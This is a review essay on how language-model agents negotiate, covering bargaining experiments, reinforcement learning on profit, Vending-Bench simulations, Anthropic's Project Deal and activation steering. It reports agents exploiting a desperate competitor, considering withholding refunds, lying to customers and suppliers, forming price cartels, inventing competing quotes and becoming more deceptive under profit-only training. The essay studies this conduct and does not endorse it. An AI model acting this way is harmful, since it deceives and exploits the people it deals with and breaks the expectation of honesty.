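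*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also finds that stronger models out-earn weaker ones, with Gemini 2.5 Pro tending to beat GPT-4.1 mini. But general capability isn't always the best predictor. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which company made a model was a better predictor of who would gain at whose expense than the model's capability ranking. How patient the prompt told the agent to be had an even stronger influence. It accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided, even though it was separate from the client's real cost of waiting. Evaluators should therefore check what a model's prompt says about patience before attributing its gains to skill at exploiting opponents.

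### How a skilled agent wins without reading its opponent

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give the most detailed account of what bargaining skill consists of. They paired five models from 2025 in every combination for 15,000 negotiations over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Neither side knew the other's price limit. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal.

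OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. It took 77% of the surplus on average and closed 95.6% of the possible deals, the highest rate among sellers. It could open high without losing deals because it lowered its price quickly enough. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and did worst on both measures, with 24% of the surplus and deals in 86% of cases.

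The o3 seller took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% from a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues call this price discrimination, meaning that the seller uses successive offers to find out what each buyer is willing to pay and charges accordingly. The gap could equally come from a fixed plan. A seller that opens at three times its limit and concedes on the same schedule to everyone will get more from a buyer who gives in quickly, without adapting to that buyer. The selfish version of Claude Opus 4.8 in the ten-dollar game may also have profited from selfless responders without adapting to them. Comparing o3's second and third offers to different buyers after identical replies would help to separate the two explanations.

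Models could even persuade weak opponents to sell at a loss. When no mutually beneficial price existed, GPT-4.1 sellers facing an o3 buyer sold below their own limit in 11.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers did so in 9.5%. But the prompts for all five models recommended aggressive opening offers and pressure tactics, so the models' harshness was partly instructed, and the tournament measured how well each model followed those instructions.

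Anchoring may explain why these results differ from the failures described earlier. In the car and grocery experiments, both sides ran on the same model, so one agent had better information but neither had more skill. The models couldn't profit from the information, and the opening prices strongly influenced the outcome. In the tournament and the consumer market, one agent was better at haggling. A bold opening offer followed by well-timed concessions works on any opponent who is easily anchored, and the agent doesn't have to work out what that opponent needs. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* describes the same vulnerability in auctions, markets and public goods games, where models conceded too much and were susceptible to anchoring and pressure.

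A model can therefore be a strong negotiator overall and still be poor at using a particular fact about its opponent. *PieArena* (2026) rates frontier agents as equal to MBA students at negotiation, which is consistent with the car and grocery results. Those results are also consistent with any advantage that agents running on Claude Opus had over agents running on the smaller Haiku when they traded in a real market, since that advantage would also be one of overall skill.

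Nobody in these experiments was in hardship. The informed agents knew their opponents' preferences or reservation prices, and the stronger agents faced opponents who were worse at bargaining. Hardship may be easier to use than a list of ten preferences, because "she needs it by Friday" directly suggests waiting, but a reservation price is at least as direct and the models didn't profit from knowing it. A model that ignores an opponent's hardship should get no credit for restraint until someone has shown that it can profit from a weakness when it tries.

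### Rewarding an agent for its own profit

Models can learn the missing skill through training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The model made sixteen attempts at each scenario, and training favoured those that ranked highest.

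In one set of runs, only the buyer was trained, against an untrained seller whose limit the buyer was given. In another, only the seller was trained, against an untrained buyer. The untrained opponent was given only the range of the trained agent's limit. Training used two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they restrict the size of each update. The table compares the trained agents with the untrained model on identical scenarios. Prices and payoffs are fractions of the surplus, and honesty is on the judge's scale from 0 to 4.

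| Trained side | Price shift in its favour | Change in its payoff | Change in its honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO bargained most aggressively but gained the least, because its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points. When it did sell, its average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, and the buyer's average payoff fell from 63% of the surplus to about −3%. Under the rules, agents trade at the midpoint of a bid and an ask, and the bid can't be lower than the ask, so a buyer that paid more than its limit must also have bid more than its limit. The harm therefore required both an aggressive seller and a buyer that failed to keep to its limit, since a more careful buyer would have walked away.

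Training may have taught the buyer to use the seller's limit, rather than only to push harder. With GRPO, the price moved in the buyer's favour by 0.31 and 0.45 in the two conditions where it knew the seller's limit, but only by 0.19 and 0.21 where it didn't. The difference was even larger with CISPO. Some of this may be because prices started higher, and had further to fall, in one of the conditions where the buyer knew the limit. The trained sellers show no such pattern. With GRPO, the seller seems to have become harsher whether or not it knew the buyer's limit, raising prices by about 0.35 when it did and by 0.33 and 0.48 when it didn't.

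The reward in these runs measured the model's share of a fixed surplus, so it directly rewarded harsh prices but not dishonesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that deception emerges from maximising profit alone. This is plausible, because a reward for profit also rewards any lie that improves the price.

The honesty scores may reflect more than honesty. In a printed pair of negotiations over salt, one from before training and one from after, the opening messages are almost the same polite filler about finding a fair price. But the trained seller asked $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17, and they settled on $6.50. The judge scored the seller's honesty 2 before training and 0 after. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say the change is more in the offers than in the language, so the judge may have marked down greedy prices as well as false statements. Training a buyer with CISPO also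 lowered the honesty scores of the untrained sellers it faced by 0.10 to 0.12, so a score seems to depend partly on the rest of the conversation.

In a third set of runs, one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. It learned to push for better prices in both roles rather than settle on an equal split, and it pushed much harder as a seller than as a buyer. When it bargained with itself, prices mostly moved in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In the CISPO version, when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's average payoff rose by 0.15 of the surplus and the buyer's fell by 0.22, so their combined gain fell from 0.90 to 0.83. Every completed deal in this game realises the whole surplus, so the drop came from more negotiations ending without a deal.

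The search that produced the emotional sellers in *EvoEmo* optimized the agent's payoff, so it also rewarded harsh prices directly. The sellers' threats and false claims emerged without being rewarded separately.

A reward based on the outcome doesn't always make an agent harsher. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. This roughly doubled the share of the surplus the models captured but reduced their deal rate. The models copied this harshness from the examples, which DeepSeek-R1 had produced under a prompt containing negotiation strategies, and no reward encouraged it at this stage. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the models against GPT-4.1, with a reward that combined following the protocol with the result of the negotiation. The models closed more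 deals again but lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward, which didn't let the models distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal.

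## Simulated businesses and real marketplaces

When bargaining is one part of a longer task, an opponent can get into trouble without an experimenter arranging it. For example, a competitor might run out of stock, or a buyer on a noticeboard might plead for a bicycle. The agent has to notice the trouble on its own and decide what to do about it, as it would when working for a client. But two cases almost never differ only in the opponent's trouble, so it is hard to tell what the agent would have charged without it.

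### A competitor with empty shelves

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. In the solo version, Vending-Bench 2, the model starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, chooses stock, sets prices and answers complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

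Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, set a record in the solo version with a balance of about $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena it faced Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The agents went by human names, and Inc. identifies GPT-5.2 as "Owen Johnson". When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 reasoned, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" and sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%, according to a summary on the website Claude World.

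The outline of this story is well supported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety, lists "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation" among the conduct Andon Labs reported. It gives no markup, and press accounts differ. Futurism describes a sale of KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at "a considerable markup". In TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the 75% is an increase in Claude's own KitKat price. In that version, the machine's customers pay more because of GPT-5.2's shortage, and GPT-5.2 itself pays nothing extra. Anthropic's wording fits a sale to the competitor better, but the percentages are second-hand and deserve less confidence than the event.

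Even an exact markup wouldn't show how harsh the offer was, because that depends on how much profit is left for the buyer, and a markup only compares the price with the seller's cost. Suppose Opus 4.6 had paid $1.00 for a chocolate bar that either machine could sell for $2.50, the price Opus 4.6 had proposed to its competitors for standard items. At a 75% markup, GPT-5.2 would pay $1.75, and the two sides would split the $1.50 profit equally. At 22%, GPT-5.2 would keep $1.28 of it. But if the bar had cost Opus 4.6 $1.50, a 75% markup would raise the price to about $2.63, and GPT-5.2 would lose money on every sale.

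Selling to GPT-5.2 may not have been the most ruthless choice, because a model that cared only about its balance might have earned more by refusing. The machines were at the same location, so some customers who found GPT-5.2's machine empty would have bought from Opus 4.6 instead, at a profit of $1.50 per bar in the first example. Selling the bar to GPT-5.2 earned 75 cents, so it was more profitable than refusing only if fewer than half of the customers who found the machine empty would have switched.

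### An order to maximise, or a choice to exploit

According to the lines Anthropic quotes from the Vending-Bench 2 prompt, the model would be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year and was "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits". Manthorpe's Sky News report, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), gives the instruction as "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Anthropic calls the language unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimisation. Anthropic isn't certain how much the wording contributed to the model's behaviour, but warns developers to be more careful with such instructions when using Opus 4.6 than they were with earlier models.

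Elsewhere in the test, the model weighed even small sums against its final balance, which supports the idea that it was following this order. After promising a customer named Bonnie a $3.50 refund, Opus 4.6 changed its mind several times about paying and finally considered skipping it "since every dollar matters". It also considered how long answering her emails would take. Anthropic points out that this was sensible, because every action used up time in the game.

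Still, neither line mentions a competitor's weakness. Opus 4.6 had to notice the shortage, see that it could make money from it and offer the goods, which comes close to a strategic choice. The two readings are therefore compatible, since the model found its own way to pursue the goal the prompt gave it. A human manager with the same orders would also have to decide whether to cheat Bonnie.

The quoted thought is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. Any wholesaler who hears that a shop is out of stock might think "I can profit from this" and still charge the usual price, because sales depend on customers needing something. To call the sale exploitation, we would have to compare it with a sale to a less needy buyer. A competitor that was running low but expected a delivery the next morning would be a better comparison than one with full shelves, because the fully stocked shop would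 have no reason to buy.

Andon Labs could make that comparison because a simulation, unlike a real market, can be rerun. It could save the simulation when GPT-5.2's shelves are empty, make many copies, and give GPT-5.2 a next-day delivery in half of them. Opus 4.6 would have the same instructions, history and bank balance in every copy, and would learn of the delivery when GPT-5.2 asked to buy. If Opus 4.6 asked a higher price when no delivery was coming, the shortage would be the cause.

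Manthorpe also reports that Opus 4.6 figured out it was in a simulation. If so, it may have seen pressuring Owen as no worse than beating someone in a game. Its offer could be just as strategic, but would be weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real shopkeeper.

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 took concerning actions more often than earlier models did, which is harder to explain by obedience alone. If the earlier models had the same instruction, something in Opus 4.6 must account for the difference. It may be more willing to exploit others, but it may instead be more capable and find more ways of making money, or be more obedient and take "what it takes" more literally.

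### What later models did

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. The other models had formed price cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 also formed cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs found no instance of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in the others.

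It also found that Opus 4.8 was much worse at business than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its own machine mostly empty, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. A model that often runs out of stock has fewer goods to sell to a desperate competitor, and one that haggles badly may not get a high price for them. Some of the improvement in conduct could therefore come from a loss of skill. But that wouldn't explain why the model stopped lying about refunds, because keeping a customer's money takes very little skill.

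Opus 4.8 also used a competitor's weakness to pressure it to return to the agreed prices. It pointed out that it and an ally had deeper reserves, and that "Eastport would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". A smaller reserve is a payoff-relevant weakness because it makes a price war harder to survive, though the demand here concerned future prices, not the terms of a sale. When the model did decline unethical actions, Andon Labs thought it did so mainly because it feared the consequences. It turned down one price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more".

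Claude Fable 5 was a partial step back, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026). It invented a competing quote to get a lower price from a supplier. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". GPT-5.2 had already run out of stock when Opus 4.6 saw an opportunity, but Fable 5 planned to create the weakness it would later use, much as the sellers in *EvoEmo* invented deadlines.

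In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose a price cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally inclined to collude, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. But Andon Labs found that a higher proportion of its emails also concerned coordination.

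Fable 5's ethical reasoning was inconsistent. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It considered withholding one payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", yet refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. A belief that nothing in a simulation matters would not explain this difference. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that it depends on how easy the conduct is to detect.

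These games also show that a model told to maximise profit doesn't have to behave badly. GPT-5.5 joined no cartels and still finished ahead of Fable 5.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. It averaged $11,181.87 in the solo version, second to GPT-6 Astra on the September leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives this figure as if it came from the competition. TechFeed puts Opus 5 second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs but not which models. They coordinated prices again, and Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 also acted as a wholesaler to its competitors, the same position Opus 4.6 had with Owen, but wholesaling is ordinary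 business unless the price rises with the customer's need.

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), which reports that none of the three models colluded with competitors but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games.

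Together, the posts are good evidence that models told to make money differ in their conduct, but they don't reliably show a trend in exploitation. Andon Labs plays a handful of games with each new model, and the competitors change every time. A competitor may also never run out of stock during a game, so a model that never sold to a desperate competitor may have shown restraint or may never have met one.

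### Selling colleagues' belongings

Anthropic has also let agents trade real goods for real people. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's San Francisco employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers went into the agent's system prompt. Each employee had a $100 budget, paid afterwards as a gift card adjusted for purchases and sales. The agents advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees. They had more than 500 items to sell and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

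Those deals came from one of four parallel markets. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees completed a survey about the results of all four markets before learning which market was real or that the models had differed.

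Random assignment makes this comparison much cleaner than the Arena's, since the same person with the same belongings might have Opus in one market and Haiku in another. The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
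| Opus instead of Haiku: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller: price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer: price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive seller: price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
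| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The average price across the four markets was $20.05, so a seller or buyer with the weaker model lost roughly an eighth of the price. Anthropic notes that the price estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good trading partners. The advantage sometimes began with the asking price. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

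As in the laboratory results on skill gaps, a higher price doesn't show that an agent noticed its opponent's weakness. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55, but the table suggests that replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku one should add only about $2.45. Opus may have pressed harder when a buyer gave way easily. However, the two averages don't cover the same items, so Opus may instead have sold more expensive things to Haiku's clients.

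### A cowboy who needs a bicycle

None of the employees was known to be in financial trouble, but one agent pretended to be. An employee called Rowan had asked it to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck" who would be much happier if he could get the thing he was bargaining for. In a market where every agent ran on Opus, it posted that it wanted to buy a bicycle, which "would just turn everything around for this poor, tired cowboy", and that it had up to $100 to spend.

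The buyer had revealed both its limit and its desperation, which a ruthless seller could have exploited. Another employee's agent offered an old folding bike in need of repair for around $75. The buyer, playing a cowboy, wiped away a tear and proposed $55. The seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer accepted.

The final price was halfway between the two offers, so nothing in the haggling suggests that the seller took advantage of the cowboy or pitied him. The opening price is harder to judge. The seller might have asked only $60 if the cowboy hadn't mentioned $100, or it may have taken the $75 from its owner's interview. It may also have recognized that the cowboy's misery was a joke. In another of the markets, a Haiku seller sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The choice of model may explain the $27 difference, but a single pair of sales can't show how much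 of it was chance.

With a similar transcript, an experimenter could rerun the sale with a buyer who made the same offers in plain English. This would test the effect of the hardship story separately from the bargaining, which was not possible with NegotiationArena's begging player.

### Did people notice?

Anthropic found that people with the weaker model got worse deals and "didn't seem to notice". Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other).

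This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 17 to 11 preference leans towards Opus and 28 people are too few to tell a modest preference from none. The fairness scale could also hide a real difference. If its ends stand for the buyer and the seller, deals in which Opus overcharged as a seller and underpaid as a buyer would cancel out and leave an average of 4. Still, participants could have compared their deals with those a better agent would have made only by looking at the other markets' results. People wouldn't ordinarily have those results, so Anthropic's worry that they might not notice a bad agent is reasonable.

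### Instructions to be aggressive

Some employees wanted a gentle agent, including one who asked for it to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the buyers would be colleagues. Another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude identify from the interviews which people had asked for aggression. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference fell to $0.95 and was no longer statistically significant. The footnote describes the outcome as a fraction of the gap between the asking and minimum prices, which is hard to reconcile with a result in dollars. Buyers who had asked for aggression didn't pay significantly less either.

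The estimates are too imprecise to support Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. A range calculated from the p-value suggests that an aggressive instruction could plausibly have lowered the price a buyer paid by as much as $3.30 or raised it by as much as $4.50. A saving of $3.30 would be larger than the $2.45 that buyers gained from having Opus. The models were also assigned at random, whereas people chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies affect how well agents perform.

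Aggression may also have had little chance to work, because the agents were trading cheap goods between colleagues and a buyer who disliked one seller's tone could often look elsewhere. An aggressive instruction might have more effect against someone with no alternative, but Project Deal could not test this.

### Warmth and dominance in a large competition

Researchers at MIT tested instructions on a much larger scale by running a competition. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write and refine prompts for negotiating agents, then had the agents negotiate with one another more than 180,000 times across several scenarios. The researchers measured whether the agents reached a deal, how much value each obtained, and how the other side felt about the negotiation.

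They found that warm agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. In the transcripts, gratitude, positive language and questions were associated with more deals and better results. Longer conversations, which were associated with dominance, more often ended without a deal. This resembles Noh and Chang's finding that disagreeable agents earned more from the deals they made but made fewer of them.

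With so many negotiations, chance is an unlikely explanation for the main patterns, which is a great advantage over Project Deal's 69 people and the Arena's four or five games. But warmth may not have caused the better results. The participants wrote whole prompts, and someone who thought to make an agent friendly may also have planned its offers better. Telling the same agent to be warm in half its negotiations and neutral in the other half would separate the effect of warmth from that of planning.

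Warmth in this sense also describes an agent's manner, and a warm agent may still ask for a lot. An agent that thanks its opponent, asks what she needs and then raises the price because of her answer would count as warm in its language and exploitative in its offers. Such an agent does well on the competition's measures as long as its opponent accepts the deal and feels well treated, so we can't judge from its success whether it was kind.

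## Changing the model's internal activity instead of its prompt

An agent that acts warm, greedy or selfless when told to may only be following its prompt. Researchers who have a copy of the model can keep the prompt the same and change the numbers the model computes while it reads and answers. If the offer then changes, the change can't be due to a new instruction.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its *activations*, for every word or word fragment, and the last layer turns these into probabilities for the next word. No single number stands for generosity, but a concept often corresponds roughly to a *direction*, a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. For *activation steering*, a researcher records the activations that go with generous and selfish answers and subtracts one average from the other. She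 then adds the difference to the activations while the model answers a neutral question, and compares its answers with those of the unsteered model. If h is the list of activations and f the direction, the steered activations are

h′ = h + αf

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model towards selfishness.

### A direction learned from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model. They collected answers to fifty moral dilemmas, about matters such as charity and helping colleagues, under five instructions to be altruistic and five to protect one's own interests. They used the average difference in Qwen's activations between the two sets of answers as an altruism direction.

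They then had Qwen play economic games without any instruction about its character. In the dictator game, it gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. Its offers in the ultimatum game also rose. The direction came from everyday dilemmas, not games, so it probably encodes more than a habit of naming a particular sum.

Steering towards selfishness worked less well. Offers fell slightly at strengths down to −2, but rose again beyond that in both games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. The rise may instead have come from damage to the model, because strong steering in either direction made its answers less coherent. Its choices stopped matching its reasoning, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Steering worked better in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Palmer et al., 2025),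 where it reliably moved models away from equal splits and towards keeping more, while persona prompts had less effect.

Steering can also change what a model writes more than what it offers. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled another model's ratings of its altruism but increased the payment by only half. When a partner had previously kept everything, steering the model toward forgiveness made it write more about rebuilding confidence but send the partner less money.

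### Replacing features in Llama

Zhang and colleagues looked for smaller components of generosity in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, which makes them useful. The dictionary for this model has more than eight million features across 32 layers.

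Zhang and colleagues wrote two prompts for the dictator game that differed in one word, "You are a generous decision maker" and "You are a selfish decision maker". The model gave away 49.1% on average under the first and 22.1% under the second, compared with 46.4% without an adjective. They calculated these averages from the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely answers. They then measured how closely each feature's direction matched the difference in activations between the two prompts, and repeated this with eight more pairs that changed the sum or used synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that scored highly in all nine pairs and always pointed the same way, and selected the 2,048 strongest.

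To test whether these features affect giving, they used *activation patching*, keeping the generous prompt but replacing the features' activations with those recorded under the selfish prompt. They also patched smaller groups of these features, sorted by how active each feature was on standard tests. "Deliberative" features were relatively more active on maths and reasoning problems, and "intuitive" ones on tests of sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions.

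| Features replaced, with the generous prompt unchanged | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| All 2,048 | 30.5% |
| 655 deliberative and intuitive features | 30.3% |
| 328 deliberative features | 38.8% |
| 327 intuitive features | 48.1% |
| 327 random features from the rest of the 2,048 | 48.6% |

The prompt described the model as generous in every row, but the model kept about 70% of the money when all the features were replaced, which obedience to the prompt can't explain. The replacement accounts for 18.6 points of the 27-point difference between the generous and selfish prompts, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Replacing the features in the opposite direction gave similar results.

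It is less clear that the features represent a motive. Zhang and colleagues examined which words each feature makes more likely. Replacing features that promote words about dividing money changed giving substantially, while replacing those that promote emotional words such as "guilt" or "happy" did almost nothing. One of the dividing features promotes "zero" and "0", and another promotes "split" and "50", so replacing them may almost directly change the number the model gives. The larger effect of the deliberative features has a similar explanation. The model had to reply with only a number and could not reason in writing, so these features, which are active in maths problems, may matter here because they deal with numbers.

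A check with three short puzzles addresses part of this concern. Zhang and colleagues steered the model along a direction built from the 655 features while it solved problems such as finding the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat. Its answers hardly changed, so the direction doesn't simply make all numbers larger or smaller. But the correct answers were 1, 5 and 7, and neither 0 nor 50 is a tempting answer to any of the puzzles, so the check could have missed a push towards those two numbers.

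### From the dictator game to other games

With no adjective in the prompt, steering in the generous direction concentrated the model's gifts in the dictator game on an equal split, and steering in the selfish direction moved them towards zero. Zhang and colleagues then used the same direction, unchanged, in other games. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with generous steering and fell to 2.8% with selfish steering. Ultimatum offers also rose with generous steering and fell with selfish steering, but Zhang and colleagues report no averages for them.

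The ultimatum result could mean that selfish steering gave the model a selfish goal that it pursued sensibly, or that steering merely lowered the number it offered. Average offers would help to distinguish the two. If steering pushed them well below the 40 or so that pays best against human responders, the second explanation would fit.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the value of a gift, so that the recipient got either $4 or 25 cents for each dollar the model gave up. These versions could reveal the model's aim, because different aims call for different gifts. To equalise the final payoffs, a dictator with $100 should give up $20 when the multiplier is 4, leaving both players with $80, and $80 when it is 0.25, leaving both with $20. A dictator who wants to do the most good per dollar should give up more at the higher multiplier, and one who habitually answers "half" would give up $50 in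 both cases. Generous steering raised the amount given up at both multipliers, with similar results for four others. The effect therefore doesn't depend on gifts being worth exactly what they cost, but an increase at both multipliers is compatible with all three explanations.

They also applied the direction to decisions about dividing $100 between a safe and a risky investment, and between today and next year. They relate the results to evidence that people's preferences in different economic areas are correlated. But nobody else receives money in these tasks, so any shift in the model's choices is a reason to doubt that the direction is specific to generosity.

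### Is a steered model still following an instruction?

A more basic objection to treating steering as evidence of a model's own inclinations is that steering may have the same effect as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues built their direction from the difference between the model's activity when it read "generous" and when it read "selfish". Adding that direction may put the model in roughly the state it would be in if the prompt had included "generous". Sun and Zhang's direction has the same weakness, because it came from answers written under instructions.

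In a partial comparison of the two methods, Tak and colleagues found that sadness made reasoning models give more in the dictator game, whether it came from the prompt or from internal steering. Nobody asked the steered models to act sad, so playing along with the user explains these results less completely than it would explain results from prompting alone.

### An altruistic persona against steering

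A sparse autoencoder can learn features from ordinary conversations, without anyone instructing the model to be generous. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used such features to compare steering with prompting in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. Llama-3.3-70B always played the responder in the ultimatum game. Forty agents in each condition accepted or rejected offers of 10 to 90 out of 100 tokens.

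Fan and colleagues gave baseline agents a neutral persona and other agents an altruistic one. The steered agents kept the neutral persona but had one feature boosted, which Claude had labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". The feature came from a dictionary of 65,536 features made by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models. Baseline agents began accepting offers above 30 tokens, while agents with the altruistic persona accepted even 10. Fan and colleagues describe feature steering as effective too, but they plot its acceptance curve without stating the threshold.

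They also steered with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they trained to predict from the activations whether the model would accept. They could aim for acceptance thresholds between 30 and 60 by adding the probe's direction at different strengths. The baseline threshold was about 30, so the probe mostly made the responder more demanding. The persona moved the responder much further towards accepting.

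Prompts could also produce gradual changes. When Fan and colleagues put six worked examples in the prompt, the threshold was about 40 if every example rejected the offer and about 10 if every example accepted. They conclude that steering has less of an advantage over prompting for altruism than for risk. In a lottery, a persona described as "barely" willing to take risks had no effect and a "slightly" willing one gambled for very small rewards, whereas feature steering produced intermediate levels of risk-taking. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also reports that feature steering controls risk-taking more smoothly, and that prompts activate unrelated concepts. In the ultimatum game, a good prompt controls the behaviour about as well as steering does, so the main reason to prefer steering is that it can reveal causes.

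The responder's role is a poor test of altruism. Accepting 10 tokens lets the proposer keep 90, which is generous, but a purely selfish responder would accept them too. The persona may have made the model kinder to the proposer, or less willing to give up tokens to punish a low offer.

The probe is even harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues labelled every accepted offer "high altruism" and every rejected one "low altruism". Since the model accepted larger offers more often, the probe may detect large offers rather than altruism, and steering with it may make the model respond to a 20-token offer as if it were a 40-token one. The average probe score also rose as they aimed for higher thresholds, even though a responder that rejects more offers should score lower on this scale.

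Under the altruistic persona, the most active features concerned payoffs, cooperation and negotiation, much as they did at baseline. In the steered agents, the most active feature was inevitably the altruism feature that had been boosted. The persona therefore changed the model's decisions without making its internal activity closely resemble a steered model's. Comparing only the ten most active features is coarse, but it gives some reason to doubt that steering reproduces what happens when a prompt makes a model more accepting.

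### Other models and other opponents

Fan and colleagues warn that too much steering produces nonsense and that boosting one feature can activate others. A steered seller might lower its price because it had become kinder or because it had lost track of its minimum price. Researchers can't tell which happened from games that need only a single number or a yes-or-no answer, and none of these experiments tested haggling over several rounds.

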